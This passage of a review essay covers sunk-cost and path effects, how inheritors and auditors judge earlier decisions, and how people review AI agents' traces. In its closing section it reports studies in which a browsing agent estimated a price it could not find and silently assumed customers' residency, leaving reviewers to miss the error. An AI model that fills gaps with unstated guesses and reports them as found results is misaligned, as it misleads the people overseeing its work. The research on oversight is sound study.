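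Because the cake's value stays at $50, people can learn little about its quality from the price. Another experiment handled quality similarly by asking participants to imagine that they had tickets for two trips on the same weekend, to Montreal and Cancun, with equally good seats. The fares in one version were $200 and $800, according to Time. Participants also said which trip they would take if cost didn't matter, so Olivola could see when they gave up the trip they wanted. They gave it up more often when the other trip had cost more, whether they or their friends had paid.

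Politeness could explain some of this, since a friend who drove 45 minutes for a cake may feel hurt if you don't finish it. So Olivola ran the potluck again with a $75 cake from a bakery 55 minutes away, and varied whether the buyer was the participant, a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger. The higher cost still made participants more inclined to finish the cake when someone else had paid, and closeness to the buyer had no obvious effect. It also made no difference whether the buyer would see what the participant did. Politeness should be strongest towards a friend who is watching, so it can't be the main explanation.

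An airline scenario looks more like an inherited project, but it is weaker evidence. As Big Think describes it, participants played the president of a company that had spent $99 million of its $100 million research budget when a competitor brought out a better plane. They were more willing to spend the last $1 million on the company's own plane if their predecessors had put most of the money into it than if the money had gone to various projects. But after spending nearly $99 million on the plane, the company had presumably finished most of it, so the last $1 million would buy more in that version and the two groups did not face the same situation.

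Olivola's participants only imagined their choices. When Negrini and colleagues used real money, people with larger past investments were less likely to continue. Tests of what people actually do with someone else's investment are very recent. The preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports what its authors call the first such test, in which people persisted more when a partner had invested effort. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four preregistered experiments with 1,481 participants and finds that another person's effort can increase persistence more than one's own. In some of its scenarios, people could put the invested resource to another use, so stopping would waste nothing. If people persist even then, a dislike of waste can't be the whole reason.

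The pull of past investment seems to weaken when continuing would harm someone else. In *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) gave people twelve short stories. In one, a babysitter takes two children to the cinema. The tickets cost either $50 or nothing, and the film turns out to be either boring or terrifying for one of the children. Across the stories, people were more willing to continue after spending more, but not when continuing would harm someone. A second experiment did not reproduce this difference, but a third, which repeated the first with a more powerful analysis, did. If that result holds up, Omar may care less about the 30 hours when he thinks about the customers whose payment records could be corrupted.

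### Taking the predecessor's side

Olivola varied what another person had paid, while Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, focused more on the other person's decision. Managers often hear that they can prevent escalation by letting a new person make the second decision, since that person has nothing to defend. Gunia and colleagues suspected that this advice fails when the new person feels connected to whoever made the first decision.

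In their first experiment, 55 students took over the investment exercise from "BG", who had put $5 million into the Consumer division, which then did badly. Some students had to imagine what BG thought and felt when he made the decision, while the others had to evaluate it objectively. The students who took BG's perspective gave the Consumer division an average of $5.29 million out of another $10 million, while the objective group gave it $3.87 million (d = 0.58).

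The second experiment replaced the divisions with an employee. Fifty-four students wrote about a day in the life of "NS", and half of them were told to take his perspective. The students then learned that NS had hired a man named Ken Arnold, whose first big project ran late and over budget. Those who had taken NS's perspective gave Ken bigger pay rises and more holiday than the others did (d = 0.59).

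The 33 economics students in the third experiment knew nothing about their predecessor. Before the investment exercise, some wrote about a time they had worked with others, and the rest about a time they had worked alone. The first group put $5.45 million into the failing division, compared with $3.33 million for the second (d = 0.96). The first group also felt worse about themselves after seeing the predecessor's results, which Gunia and colleagues take as a sign that they were justifying his choice as if it were their own. But their average rating was 3.00 on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, compared with 3.67 for the second group, so the average student in the first group felt neutral.

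These experiments included 142 people altogether, and the first two results only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.04 in both). By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference in the first runs from $0.1 million to $2.8 million. None of the participants had made the original choice themselves, so the results can show that a connection to a predecessor makes an inheritor more loyal to the predecessor's choice, but not whether such an inheritor is as loyal as the person who made it.

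Gunia and colleagues measured something different from Olivola, which may explain why their results seem to contradict Olivola's finding that closeness didn't matter. Olivola asked whether a larger past cost influences people more when a friend has paid it. Gunia and colleagues never varied the past cost, so a connection to the predecessor may have raised support for that person's choice without making anyone more sensitive to what it had cost. Taking someone's perspective can also bring their reasons to mind. A student who imagines BG choosing the Consumer division may think of arguments for it, and would then be responding to those arguments rather than defending BG. This explanation is less plausible for the third experiment, where students had no particular person to imagine.

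### A goal that someone else missed

Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, found that inheriting a goal made people less committed to it. They also separated choosing a goal from working towards it, although the same person usually does both.

Lee and colleagues studied students in groups of three. The first student set a goal for what share of the letter "a"s in a passage they would circle in one minute, such as 80%. The second received the same goal and also worked on it for a minute. The third did no circling and learned that they were replacing someone who had set this goal and missed it. The researchers kept only the groups in which the first two students both missed the goal. Each student then planned how to divide two more minutes between the old goal and a new one for circling the letter "i". Reaching either goal would pay 10 cents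 for each percentage point in that goal.

A second experiment used a longer text and asked how willing people were to continue, on a scale where 50 was neutral.

| Position | Experiment 1: share of time for the old goal | Experiment 2: willingness to continue (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and worked on it | 71% | 85 |
| Received the goal and worked on it | 60% | 76 |
| Inherited the goal after someone else missed it | 51% | 66 |

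Commitment fell at each step in both experiments. In the first, with 31 groups, only the difference between setting a goal and inheriting it was statistically reliable. Lee and colleagues report that this difference was again reliable in the second, with 30 groups. So choosing the goal and working on it may both add to commitment, but the samples are too small to show how much each contributes.

The inheritors' 51% is almost exactly an even split, and their answers varied only about half as much as those of the other groups. People often divide things equally when they have no reason to prefer one option. Many inheritors may have had no opinion about a task they had never tried, rather than judging the old goal to be bad. In the second experiment, they still leaned towards continuing.

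It also isn't clear that continuing was a mistake. The average goal in the first experiment was 74% of 110 letters, or about 81. Suppose a student had circled 60 letters in the first minute. Their progress carried over, so they had two minutes to find 21 more. Giving up would mean losing $7.40 they could easily earn. A student who had circled only 20 should probably have switched. The students who had done the task knew how fast they were, while the inheritors knew only how their predecessor had done, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the evidence they had.

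Lee and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule out self-justification as the cause. They reject it because the difference remained after they adjusted for how responsible people felt. But they measured responsibility with two questions after the decision, and people don't always know or admit that they are defending themselves.

### Writing off a predecessor's work

None of these inheritors clearly turned against what they took over, but managers sometimes seem to. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after their senior executives had changed. Escalation research predicts this, since the executives who approved a loan have a reason to keep hoping for repayment.

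The same pattern could mean that the new executives corrected an error or made one. Suppose the old executives expected borrowers to repay $95 million of a $100 million portfolio, and their successors expect $80 million. If the borrowers repay $81 million, the old executives were protecting their loans and the successors were right. If the borrowers repay $94 million, the successors wrote off loans that were mostly sound. The number of write-offs is the same in both cases, so only the later repayments can show whether the successors were biased or were correcting an error.

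Boards often replace executives because loans are already going bad, and a bank in that position would write off more loans whoever was in charge. New chief executives also have an incentive to take large write-offs in their first year, a practice accountants call "taking a big bath", because investors blame early losses on the predecessor and a low starting point makes later profits look better. An early write-off is therefore poor evidence that a newcomer judges the loans more accurately, unless one also knows what happened to them afterward.

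Omar's incentives resemble those of a new chief executive. If he approves the script and it corrupts the payment records, people will ask why he approved it, but if he discards a sound script, the 30 lost hours will look like Dana's mistake. So he could reject good work because that is safer for him, even if he reads the evidence without bias.

### Supervisors who hired, opposed or inherited

Omar's task is similar to that of a supervisor rating an employee, because both judge the ongoing work of someone who acts independently. The supervisor may have hired the employee, opposed the hire, or inherited the employee.

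In an early experiment, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) had 298 business students evaluate a store manager whose results had been poor for two years. Some students had promoted the manager themselves, and the others learned that someone else had. Those who had promoted the manager gave more favorable evaluations. As with the investment exercise, there was no right answer to compare the evaluations with, so the students who had made the promotion may have been too kind, or those who inherited it too harsh.

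Schoorman followed this up in 1988 with real supervisors and employees at a large public organisation. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015) describe the design in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*. Some supervisors had taken no part in hiring the employee they were rating, while others had taken part and either agreed or disagreed with the decision. Compared with supervisors who had taken no part, those who had agreed gave higher ratings and those who had disagreed gave lower ones, although the second difference was weaker.

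Supervisors who disagreed with the decision had taken part in the same process as those who agreed. If taking part were enough to create loyalty, they should also have rated the employee more highly than an outsider would, but they gave lower ratings. Whether supervisors agreed with the choice at the time seems to have mattered more than whether they helped to make it. This fits the finding of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that people's initial preferences accounted for the effect of responsibility.

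However, these supervisors were not randomly assigned their opinions, so the low ratings may have been accurate. A supervisor who opposed a candidate may have spotted a real weakness that later showed up in the work, or the employee may have done worse under a boss who never wanted them.

Angelovski and colleagues built a laboratory version that deals with much of this. Each session had five managers, five employees who already worked for them and six candidates. After the candidates filled in a personality questionnaire, each manager recommended one for hiring. Each manager then received three employees: the candidate they had recommended, a candidate they had passed over but top management assigned to them anyway, and one of the existing employees. All the employees read the same two-page business case and answered two questions about it. The managers and three outside experts rated the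 answers, and the experts' ratings served as the standard.

In all four variants of the experiment, managers rated the person they had chosen too favourably or the person they had passed over too harshly. When managers had money at stake in their ratings, or had first done the task themselves, they rated both employees lower, and the bias shifted from favouring the chosen employee to underrating the rejected one. Managers who were better at the task were also more biased. Angelovski and colleagues suggest that doing well made them more confident in their hiring decision.

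The fellow employees are the most relevant group for a study of inheritors because they had no part in the hiring. They also rated each other's answers, and in three of the four variants they too favoured the person the manager had chosen over the one the manager had rejected. Angelovski and colleagues suggest conformity as the reason. The manager's choice was weak evidence of quality, since it was based on a personality questionnaire, which is a poor guide to how well someone analyses a business case. Yet the employees gave it more weight than the actual answers, which they could read for themselves. So people can adopt someone else's preference without having made, supported or opposed the original decision.

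### Confidence in a ready-made answer

Inheritors might also trust a choice more than its author does. Koehler found that people who receive a hypothesis from someone else can be more confident in it than people who came up with it themselves. This is likely because people who have to think of an answer usually consider several, and remembering the ones they rejected makes them more aware that they could be wrong. People who see only the final answer have fewer alternatives in mind.

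On Monday, Dana may have considered the vendor's tool, a manual export and a custom script, and picked the script with some hesitation. Omar sees only the script and the agent's treatment of duplicate customers, and he may not even recognise the latter as a choice. He could therefore be less attached to the script than Dana but more confident that it is correct. Whether he learns about the alternatives depends largely on the handover notes.

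Most of the experiments above could not have detected this effect, because participants knew what their predecessor had turned down. Inheritors in the investment exercise saw the results of both divisions, and the students evaluating Ken Arnold had also read about the other candidate. Real inheritors often don't know what was turned down, so these experiments may underestimate how readily people accept a choice whose alternatives they can't see.

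### When inheriting a choice weakens, keeps or reverses its pull

People who inherit a decision are least inclined to stick with it when they had no opinion on it originally, feel no tie to the person who made it, and can see what the alternatives were. The letter-circling students and the card players were roughly in this position, and they were less inclined to continue than people who had made the choice themselves.

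Inheriting a decision does much less to reduce the influence of money and effort already spent. In Olivola's scenarios, people stuck with a choice because of a stranger's spending as well as their own. Inheritors who agreed with the original decision, or who identify with their predecessor, may also be about as committed to it as the person who made it, although no experiment has directly compared such inheritors with original decision-makers given the same evidence.

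The pull can reverse when the inheritor opposed the choice from the start or stands to gain from making the predecessor look bad. If Omar argued for the vendor's tool on Monday and Dana overruled him, he may judge her script more harshly than a stranger would. The evidence for this is the thinnest of the three, resting mainly on one field study without random assignment and one laboratory experiment, since the bank write-offs could equally be sound corrections. But it gives companies a reason to ask who made a decision and what the overseer thought of it at the time.

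## How observers judge a later act by what came before it

The auditor who reads the migration log next month has no stake in the script. She only has to judge whether Omar's approval was right, or at least wise. If the past influences people's judgments only because they have something to defend or finish, her verdict should depend entirely on what Omar knew and what he could still change.

The closest research on how people judge whether a later act is right is about moral decisions. In much of it, participants judge a second act after choosing the first one themselves, so they aren't observers. The research can still help identify influences that might also affect someone who only watches.

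### Two moral choices in a row

Psychologists usually study moral dilemmas one at a time. A typical dilemma asks whether you would harm one person to spare several others. Researchers call it utilitarian to harm the one person, because that minimizes total harm, and deontological to refuse, because that follows a rule against harming people. In a study by Frechen and Brouwer (2022), *Wait, did I do that?*, 239 people faced two such choices in a row within one story. People mostly made the same kind of choice both times, but they switched in about 29% of cases.

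The matches can't show that the first choice influenced the second. Someone who always refuses to harm people will refuse both times. Even if answers were random, with each having a 70% chance of being utilitarian, two answers would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Testing for influence requires a comparison with people who face a choice without an earlier one. Frechen and Brouwer made this comparison in a second study, in which 63 people read stories with a single decision. People were generally less willing to harm one person to spare several if they had already made a decision in the same story.

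This may be a path effect, but the first decision also changes the situation. By the second choice, someone in the story has already been harmed, so a person who cares about who has suffered so far has a new fact to consider.

*Sequential decision-making impacts moral judgment* (Bostyn and Roets, 2022) reports five preregistered studies with 1,890 people. When repeated dilemmas involved the same potential victims, answering them in sequence changed which judgements people favoured. Many participants wanted to spread the harm, as well as to avoid or minimise it. In one study, some participants decided how many of six shocks to divert from a group to a single person. Diverting all six would have minimised the harm, and diverting none would have avoided actively harming anyone. But 32% diverted exactly one, leaving five for the group.

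People who want to spread harm have a legitimate reason to consider the past. If one person took the last shock, a fair-minded judge may think it is somebody else's turn. The harm each person has already suffered is therefore part of the present situation, and an experimenter who leaves it out will mistake fairness for a path effect. The people who diverted one shock chose the whole split at once, so they can't have been reacting to an earlier choice.

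In both sets of experiments, participants made the first choice themselves. The auditor might share their concern for fairness, but the results can't show whether a first decision made by someone else would change her view of the second one.

### When the sunk cost is harm

Sunk costs can also include harm already done. Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019), in *Wronging past rights*, asked 1,592 people to imagine one of two projects. In the first, you are developing a cure for a painful but treatable disease, and the experiments kill monkeys. You then learn that another firm is selling a better and cheaper cure. In one version you have already killed 900 of the 1,000 monkeys you need, and in the other you need only 100 and haven't started. Finishing means killing 100 monkeys either way. In the second project, you are building a highway that requires demolishing people's homes, and you learn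 that another branch of government is building a bridge that will relieve the traffic better.

For comparison, some participants read versions with pine trees instead of monkeys, or government land covered in weeds instead of homes. In the first two experiments, 909 people rated their willingness to finish the project. In the third, 683 people read only the immoral versions and rated whether finishing would be morally acceptable. The table gives the effect of having already used up 900 of the monkeys, trees or plots, again as d.

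| What finishing would destroy | Effect on willingness to finish | Effect on moral acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 monkeys | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 100 pine trees | 0.26 | Not asked |
| 100 homes | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 100 plots of government land | 0.36 | Not asked |

People were more willing to continue a project that had become pointless when they had already done most of the damage. The effect looks larger when continuing is immoral, but that difference was statistically reliable only in the highway case. Meyers and colleagues are cautious about the difference because laboratory monkeys may be worth more than pine trees, so the earlier investment may simply have been bigger.

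The effect on acceptability is smaller but more relevant to the auditor, because an acceptability rating is a moral judgment, whereas someone may be willing to do something they consider wrong.

The highway result may have an innocent explanation. The last 100 demolitions complete a road across 1,000 plots in one version and across 100 plots in the other, so the same harm completes a much longer road. The bridge makes both roads less useful, but perhaps not useless. This objection applies less to the drug story, although a drug tested on 1,000 animals may be better understood than one tested on 100. The researchers also removed 832 participants, about a third of those recruited, for failing comprehension questions. If one version was harder to follow, the people who remained in the two groups may have differed.

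Each story put these participants in charge of the project, so they were not observers either. Some may have been justifying what "they" had done. A version about another researcher's monkeys would show whether bystanders also become more lenient.

The results seem to conflict with those of Hamzagic and colleagues, who found that money already spent stopped influencing people when continuing would harm someone. But in the babysitter story, the past cost was the price of the tickets, and the harm to the child was new. In the monkey story, harm had already been done, and continuing meant more of the same. Perhaps past spending does little to make people accept a new kind of harm, while past harm makes them more willing to accept more of it, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

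### Does one wrong act lead to another?

Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who have done something questionable may feel less inhibited about continuing, as dieters who break their diet sometimes go on to overeat. If this were a general tendency, earlier wrongdoing would make later wrongdoing more likely in many kinds of experiment.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 132 results, covering 14,443 people, from experiments in which some participants did, recalled or imagined something wrong and then had a chance to act well or badly. Earlier wrongdoing did not reliably increase later wrongdoing under any of the conditions the paper examined. The only reliable effect was compensation, in which people did more good after doing wrong. This effect was small (Hedges' g of 0.27, which can be read like Cohen's d) and appeared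 only in studies that measured good deeds.

Even that figure may be too high. In a companion analysis of 217 results, Ferguson and colleagues found that people sometimes behave worse after behaving well (g = 0.25). The experiment that made this effect famous reported a d of 0.87, but a replication across many laboratories found only 0.15.

The meta-analysis is evidence against the idea that one wrong generally leads to another, but it doesn't contradict the result with the monkeys. Many of the experiments it pooled paired two unrelated acts, such as recalling a time you hurt someone and then deciding whether to donate to charity. People may compensate for a past wrong when they move on to something else, but continue the wrong when it is part of an unfinished project.

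Observers seem to expect one immoral act to lead to more. *On the Highway to Hell*, by Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, reports four studies of how people judge someone who has acted immorally. Participants thought that such a person would be more likely to act immorally in the future than in the past, and would have a worse character. An observer can reasonably treat a bad act as evidence of bad character, but that character was probably there before the act, so the evidence should lower her opinion of the person's past about as much as her expectations for their future. To expect the future to be worse, she must also believe that the act changes the person, and the pooled experiments give that belief little support. She might have a better reason if the person got away with it and so learned that nobody was checking.

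### A slow decline in someone else's conduct

An auditor may also worry about a decline so gradual that no single step stands out. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported strong evidence that people accept such declines more readily than sudden ones, but Bazerman no longer stands by the paper.

In the first of the paper's four studies, 76 people saw 16 photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the truth. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by roughly 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Everyone saw the same estimates in the last six rounds, and participants approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after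 the sudden jump.

They had a financial stake in their decisions. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, while the computer checked one estimate in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved it and it was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents, and the fine averaged 50 cents if the estimate was that far off, so even someone who knew it was false could expect to gain 6 cents. People in the gradual group may also have approved several inflated estimates by then, so they would have had their own record of approvals while judging another person's conduct.

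At least part of the difference in approvals may have come from what people believed about the jars rather than how much dishonesty they would tolerate, because the two groups had seen different evidence. One group could learn from the first ten estimates what $10 in pennies looks like, while the other saw estimates that became steadily less accurate. Nobody received feedback, so a person who didn't trust their own eye could sensibly have relied on the numbers they had seen. The second study, with 74 people, fits this explanation. After 12 rounds, participants had to estimate the amount themselves, and earned money only if they were within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's average was $11.14, and the other group's was $10.23.

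It is now doubtful that these results are real. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original results, and he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He also reported there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. The paper therefore can't be used as evidence that people overlook slow declines in conduct, though they may well do so.

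### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Anyone who judges a series of decisions in hindsight usually knows how the earlier ones turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with the results. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the decision maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave better ratings when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker.

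The first of those studies had only 20 participants, who each rated decisions with both good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it in a preregistered online study with 692 people. They showed each participant only one kind of outcome, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. The effect was in the same direction as in the original, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists the replication as successful. This makes outcome bias one of the better-supported findings about observers.

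Whether it is a mistake to judge a decision by its outcome depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose the auditor can't tell whether Omar checked the script before he approved it. The outcome, good or bad, is then legitimate evidence of whether he was careless. In the company's records, 100 careful approvals led to 5 cases of corrupted data and 100 careless ones led to 25. If the script Omar approved corrupted the payment records, the chance that he was careless rises from 50% to 83%, because 25 of the 30 bad outcomes followed careless approvals. If nothing went wrong, it falls to 44% (75 out of 170).

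If the log shows exactly which checks Omar ran and what he saw, the auditor can no longer learn from the outcome how careful he was, so it shouldn't change her rating. Baron and Hershey put their students in the same position as this auditor. A death after surgery could give a student reason to think the stated risk was too low, but not to think less of a doctor who had been given the same figure.

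Hindsight bias is the tendency to misremember how predictable a result was. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that this bias and the outcome itself independently affect how people evaluate a decision. An auditor who correctly remembers that the risk looked small on Wednesday may therefore still mark Omar down because the records were corrupted.

The evidence that outcomes affect moral judgements is weaker than the evidence that they affect ratings of how well someone decided. Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) reported that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems, especially when the victim is identified. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) did not reproduce the result in its main preregistered analysis, though one failed replication doesn't rule out an effect on moral judgements.

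Outcome bias becomes a path effect only if it carries over to the next decision. Suppose two engineers approve equally risky steps with the same information, and only one is lucky. If an auditor then rates the lucky engineer's next approval above the other engineer's identical one, she is responding to luck. The students' willingness to let someone decide for them is the closest evidence of this, because it concerns future decisions. But they were rating a person, and having them rate that person's next decision would be a more direct test.

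### Trusting people who persist

Observers may also think better of people who persist. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), 429 people read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. The executive either paid to finish the product or abandoned it. Participants rated the executive who persisted higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77, d = 0.41) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35, d = 0.40). The difference in ability ratings was smaller and not statistically reliable (4.13 against 3.97, d = 0.18).

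Participants also rated the persistent executive as funnier (d = 0.29), though a decision about product development is no evidence of a sense of humour. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general liking for people who stick with things. Integrity and benevolence ratings rose more than ability ratings, so general liking can't explain the whole effect, but they didn't rise significantly more than humour ratings.

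In the second experiment, 602 observers played a trust game after learning whether another player had persisted in the same scenario. Each observer could send that player any part of a small sum, the researchers tripled whatever the observer sent, and the player could return some of it. Observers sent 60% of their money to players who had persisted and 47% to players who had not. The other players were fictional, and the researchers assigned their choices at random, so differences between real people can't explain the gap.

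A third experiment tested whether this trust was justified. Among 1,589 real players, those who chose to persist said they would return 35% of the tripled money on average, compared with 31% for the others. Because the money is tripled, an observer breaks even when a player returns a third of it. Each dollar sent would therefore bring back $1.05 from a persistent player and $0.93 from the others, so observers who wanted to make money were right to favour the persistent players. The advantage is far from certain, however, because both averages are close to the break-even point and the researchers excluded 43% of recruits for failing comprehension checks.

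Persistence was therefore some evidence, though weak, of how people would treat a partner's money. It was no evidence of whether the inferior product was worth finishing. The auditor could learn from Dana's attachment to the script that she keeps her commitments and still conclude that the script should have been abandoned on Tuesday.

A comparison in Umphres's (2020) doctoral dissertation comes closer to a direct test for a path effect. In three domains, observers rated people who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. When there was no earlier investment, observers instead preferred people who declined to invest. So the same kind of decision made a good or bad impression depending on its history, even though the observers had invested nothing themselves.

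The reversal is partly reasonable as a judgment of character, because someone who continues a failing project may be keeping a promise, an excuse not available to someone who starts a hopeless one. It is harder to defend as a judgment of competence, because continuing is no more competent than starting if the expected costs and benefits from now on are the same. The higher competence ratings suggest that observers let their regard for the person affect their view of the decision, although the later experiment on the chief executive found little effect on ratings of ability.

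If persistence earns trust, people might persist to impress whoever is watching. Dorison and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by telling some players that their choice would be visible and others that it would be private. Visibility made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.05, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.32). They suggest that people may have learned to think about their reputation even when nobody is looking, but the result is also consistent with people not thinking about their reputation.

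The trust probably depends on what observers think goes on in the mind of whoever persists. Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, asked people to imagine a character as a human adult, a child, a baby, various animals or a robot, and to predict which of two identical-looking rocks it would keep, one that had been easy to get or one that had been hard. People expected an adult to favour the hard-won rock more than any other character would. Their predictions were closely related to whether they thought the character could see an action as wasteful.

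Predictions about the robot were mixed. The 90 people in the first experiment expected it to favour the hard-won rock, although they strongly denied that it could feel regret. In the second, 220 people predicted either this choice or one where the effort of getting the rocks still lay ahead. Those asked about past effort did not expect the robot to favour the hard-won rock. If observers trust persistent people because they see loyalty or a dislike of waste behind the persistence, they may not extend the same trust to a coding agent that carries on with a failing script. The experiments measured only predictions, so it is still unknown whether observers would trust such an agent as much.

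## Reviewing an AI agent's trajectory after the fact

In the experiments on observers, participants read a few sentences describing what someone had chosen and why. The auditor of the migration has no such account of the choices, most of which the agent made, so she has to find out what they were before she can judge them.

### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer can look at an agent's work at three levels of detail. The final output is the answer, file or code that the agent hands over. The summary is a few lines, usually written by the agent, describing what it did. The full trace is the trajectory as the interface displays it, with the actions in order and often the agent's stated reasons and screenshots of the pages it visited. For the migration, these would be the converted tables, Monday's note that the row counts matched, and a log with hundreds of entries.

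A reviewer can miss an early assumption at all three levels. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults. The teacher mentions the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price it returned matches the website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy. On arrival the teacher has to pay a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state and bought tickets on that basis.

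Everything the teacher checked was true. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such a result task-valid, because it satisfies the request as written, but not user-valid, because it doesn't suit the person's circumstances. A more capable agent could make the same mistake, since the request didn't mention where the children lived. Comparing the price with the website can't reveal the error, because the website does list that price. To find it, the teacher would have to think to check residency, and has no reason to do so when the total looks correct.

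Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw something similar with real users. In the first of their three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser while a person can watch, edit the plan or take over. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed that, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

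The agent consistently assumed the opposite for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. Aquarium visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, so the agent may have chosen whichever price took the fewest clicks. If the agent never ticks the box, the trace contains no action for a reviewer to question.

### One analysis or several

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment on how far people's conclusions depend on the path an agent takes. They used data analysis, where several defensible methods can give different answers. An analyst has to decide which outliers to remove, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and how size affects the chance of winning fights among capuchin monkeys.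 For each question, an AI agent had carried out nine analyses that experts had specified. The results ranged from negative to positive.

The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each of them went through the following steps once for each question:

1. They read about the data and marked the relationship they thought most likely, along with a range of plausible alternatives. This was their prior belief.
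2. They looked at results that the researchers described as AI-generated. For one question they saw a single analysis, which was always the lowest or the highest of the nine. For the other they saw several, along with the choices that had led to each result. Half of the participants saw three analyses (the lowest, median and highest) and half saw all nine.
3. The results disappeared, and they marked their belief again. This was their posterior belief.

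The researchers therefore manipulated only the number of analyses. Their main measure was the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first belief towards the value they are shown:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed value − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the displayed value, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Suppose a participant first guesses that parents have 2 fewer affairs per 100 people than non-parents. The agent's analysis gives 8 more, and the participant's final answer is 4 more. The weight of advice is (4 − (−2)) / (8 − (−2)) = 6/10 = 0.6. When people saw several analyses, the researchers used the highest or lowest result as the displayed value, whichever the person had moved towards. If another participant with the same first guess sees results of 8 fewer, no difference and 8 more, and ends at 1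 more, the displayed value is 8 more and the weight is (1 − (−2)) / 10 = 0.3.

The published results give the differences between conditions, with the plausible range for each in brackets.

| Measure | Several analyses compared with one extreme analysis | Nine analyses compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Distance from the median result, in standard units | −0.95 (−1.78 to −0.10) | −0.45 (−1.66 to 0.77) |
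| Seconds spent reviewing | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (−64 to 115) |
| Difficulty of the material, rated 1–9 | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |

People who saw several analyses moved less of the way toward an extreme result than people who saw only that result. The difference was about 28 percentage points (standardised effect −0.63). The main test pooled the people who saw three analyses with those who saw nine. The comparison between those two groups was not preregistered, had only 24 people in each group, and leaves open whether the extra six analyses made any difference.

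Participants saw several defensible analyses that disagreed about whether the relationship was positive or negative, but this did not clearly make them less certain. The range of values they considered plausible hardly widened (standardised effect 0.09, −0.23 to 0.39). They also rarely thought of other analyses. When asked what they would try next, six named a specific alternative model or factor, and ten more said only that they would change the model or the factors in some way. This fits Koehler's suggestion that people who receive a ready-made answer have fewer alternatives in mind.

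The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Participants who saw a single analysis always saw the lowest or highest of the nine, but an agent that picked one at random would choose one of those two only two times in nine. The researchers also departed from their plan by removing weights below −0.5 or above 1.5. They had some reason to, because the formula gives extreme values when the displayed value is close to the first guess. For example, someone who starts at 7.9, sees 8 and ends at 7.5 gets a weight of −4. But choosing the cutoffs after seeing the data makes the exact size of the effect less certain.

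### A path effect without personal responsibility

None of the 48 participants had chosen an analysis, so they had no decision or investment of their own to protect. Their conclusions still depended on the agent's choices, because they tended to move towards whichever extreme they saw. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or option a person sees.

People can reasonably move towards the only available result, because a competent analysis is evidence. Eight more analyses provide more evidence, so people who saw one result and people who saw nine did not have the same s, in the notation used earlier. The experiment therefore combines anchoring with ordinary learning. An experimenter could separate the two by showing everyone all nine results and varying only which one the agent had reported as its own.

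The migration can illustrate a pure path effect. Suppose the agent has so far worked only on a test copy, and the company can still keep either the newest or the oldest record of a duplicate customer at the same cost. The log describes both rules equally well. If Omar approves "newest" when the agent used "newest", but would have approved "oldest" if it had used "oldest", his judgement depends on the agent's path. Self-justification and fear of regret can't explain this, since he chose neither rule.

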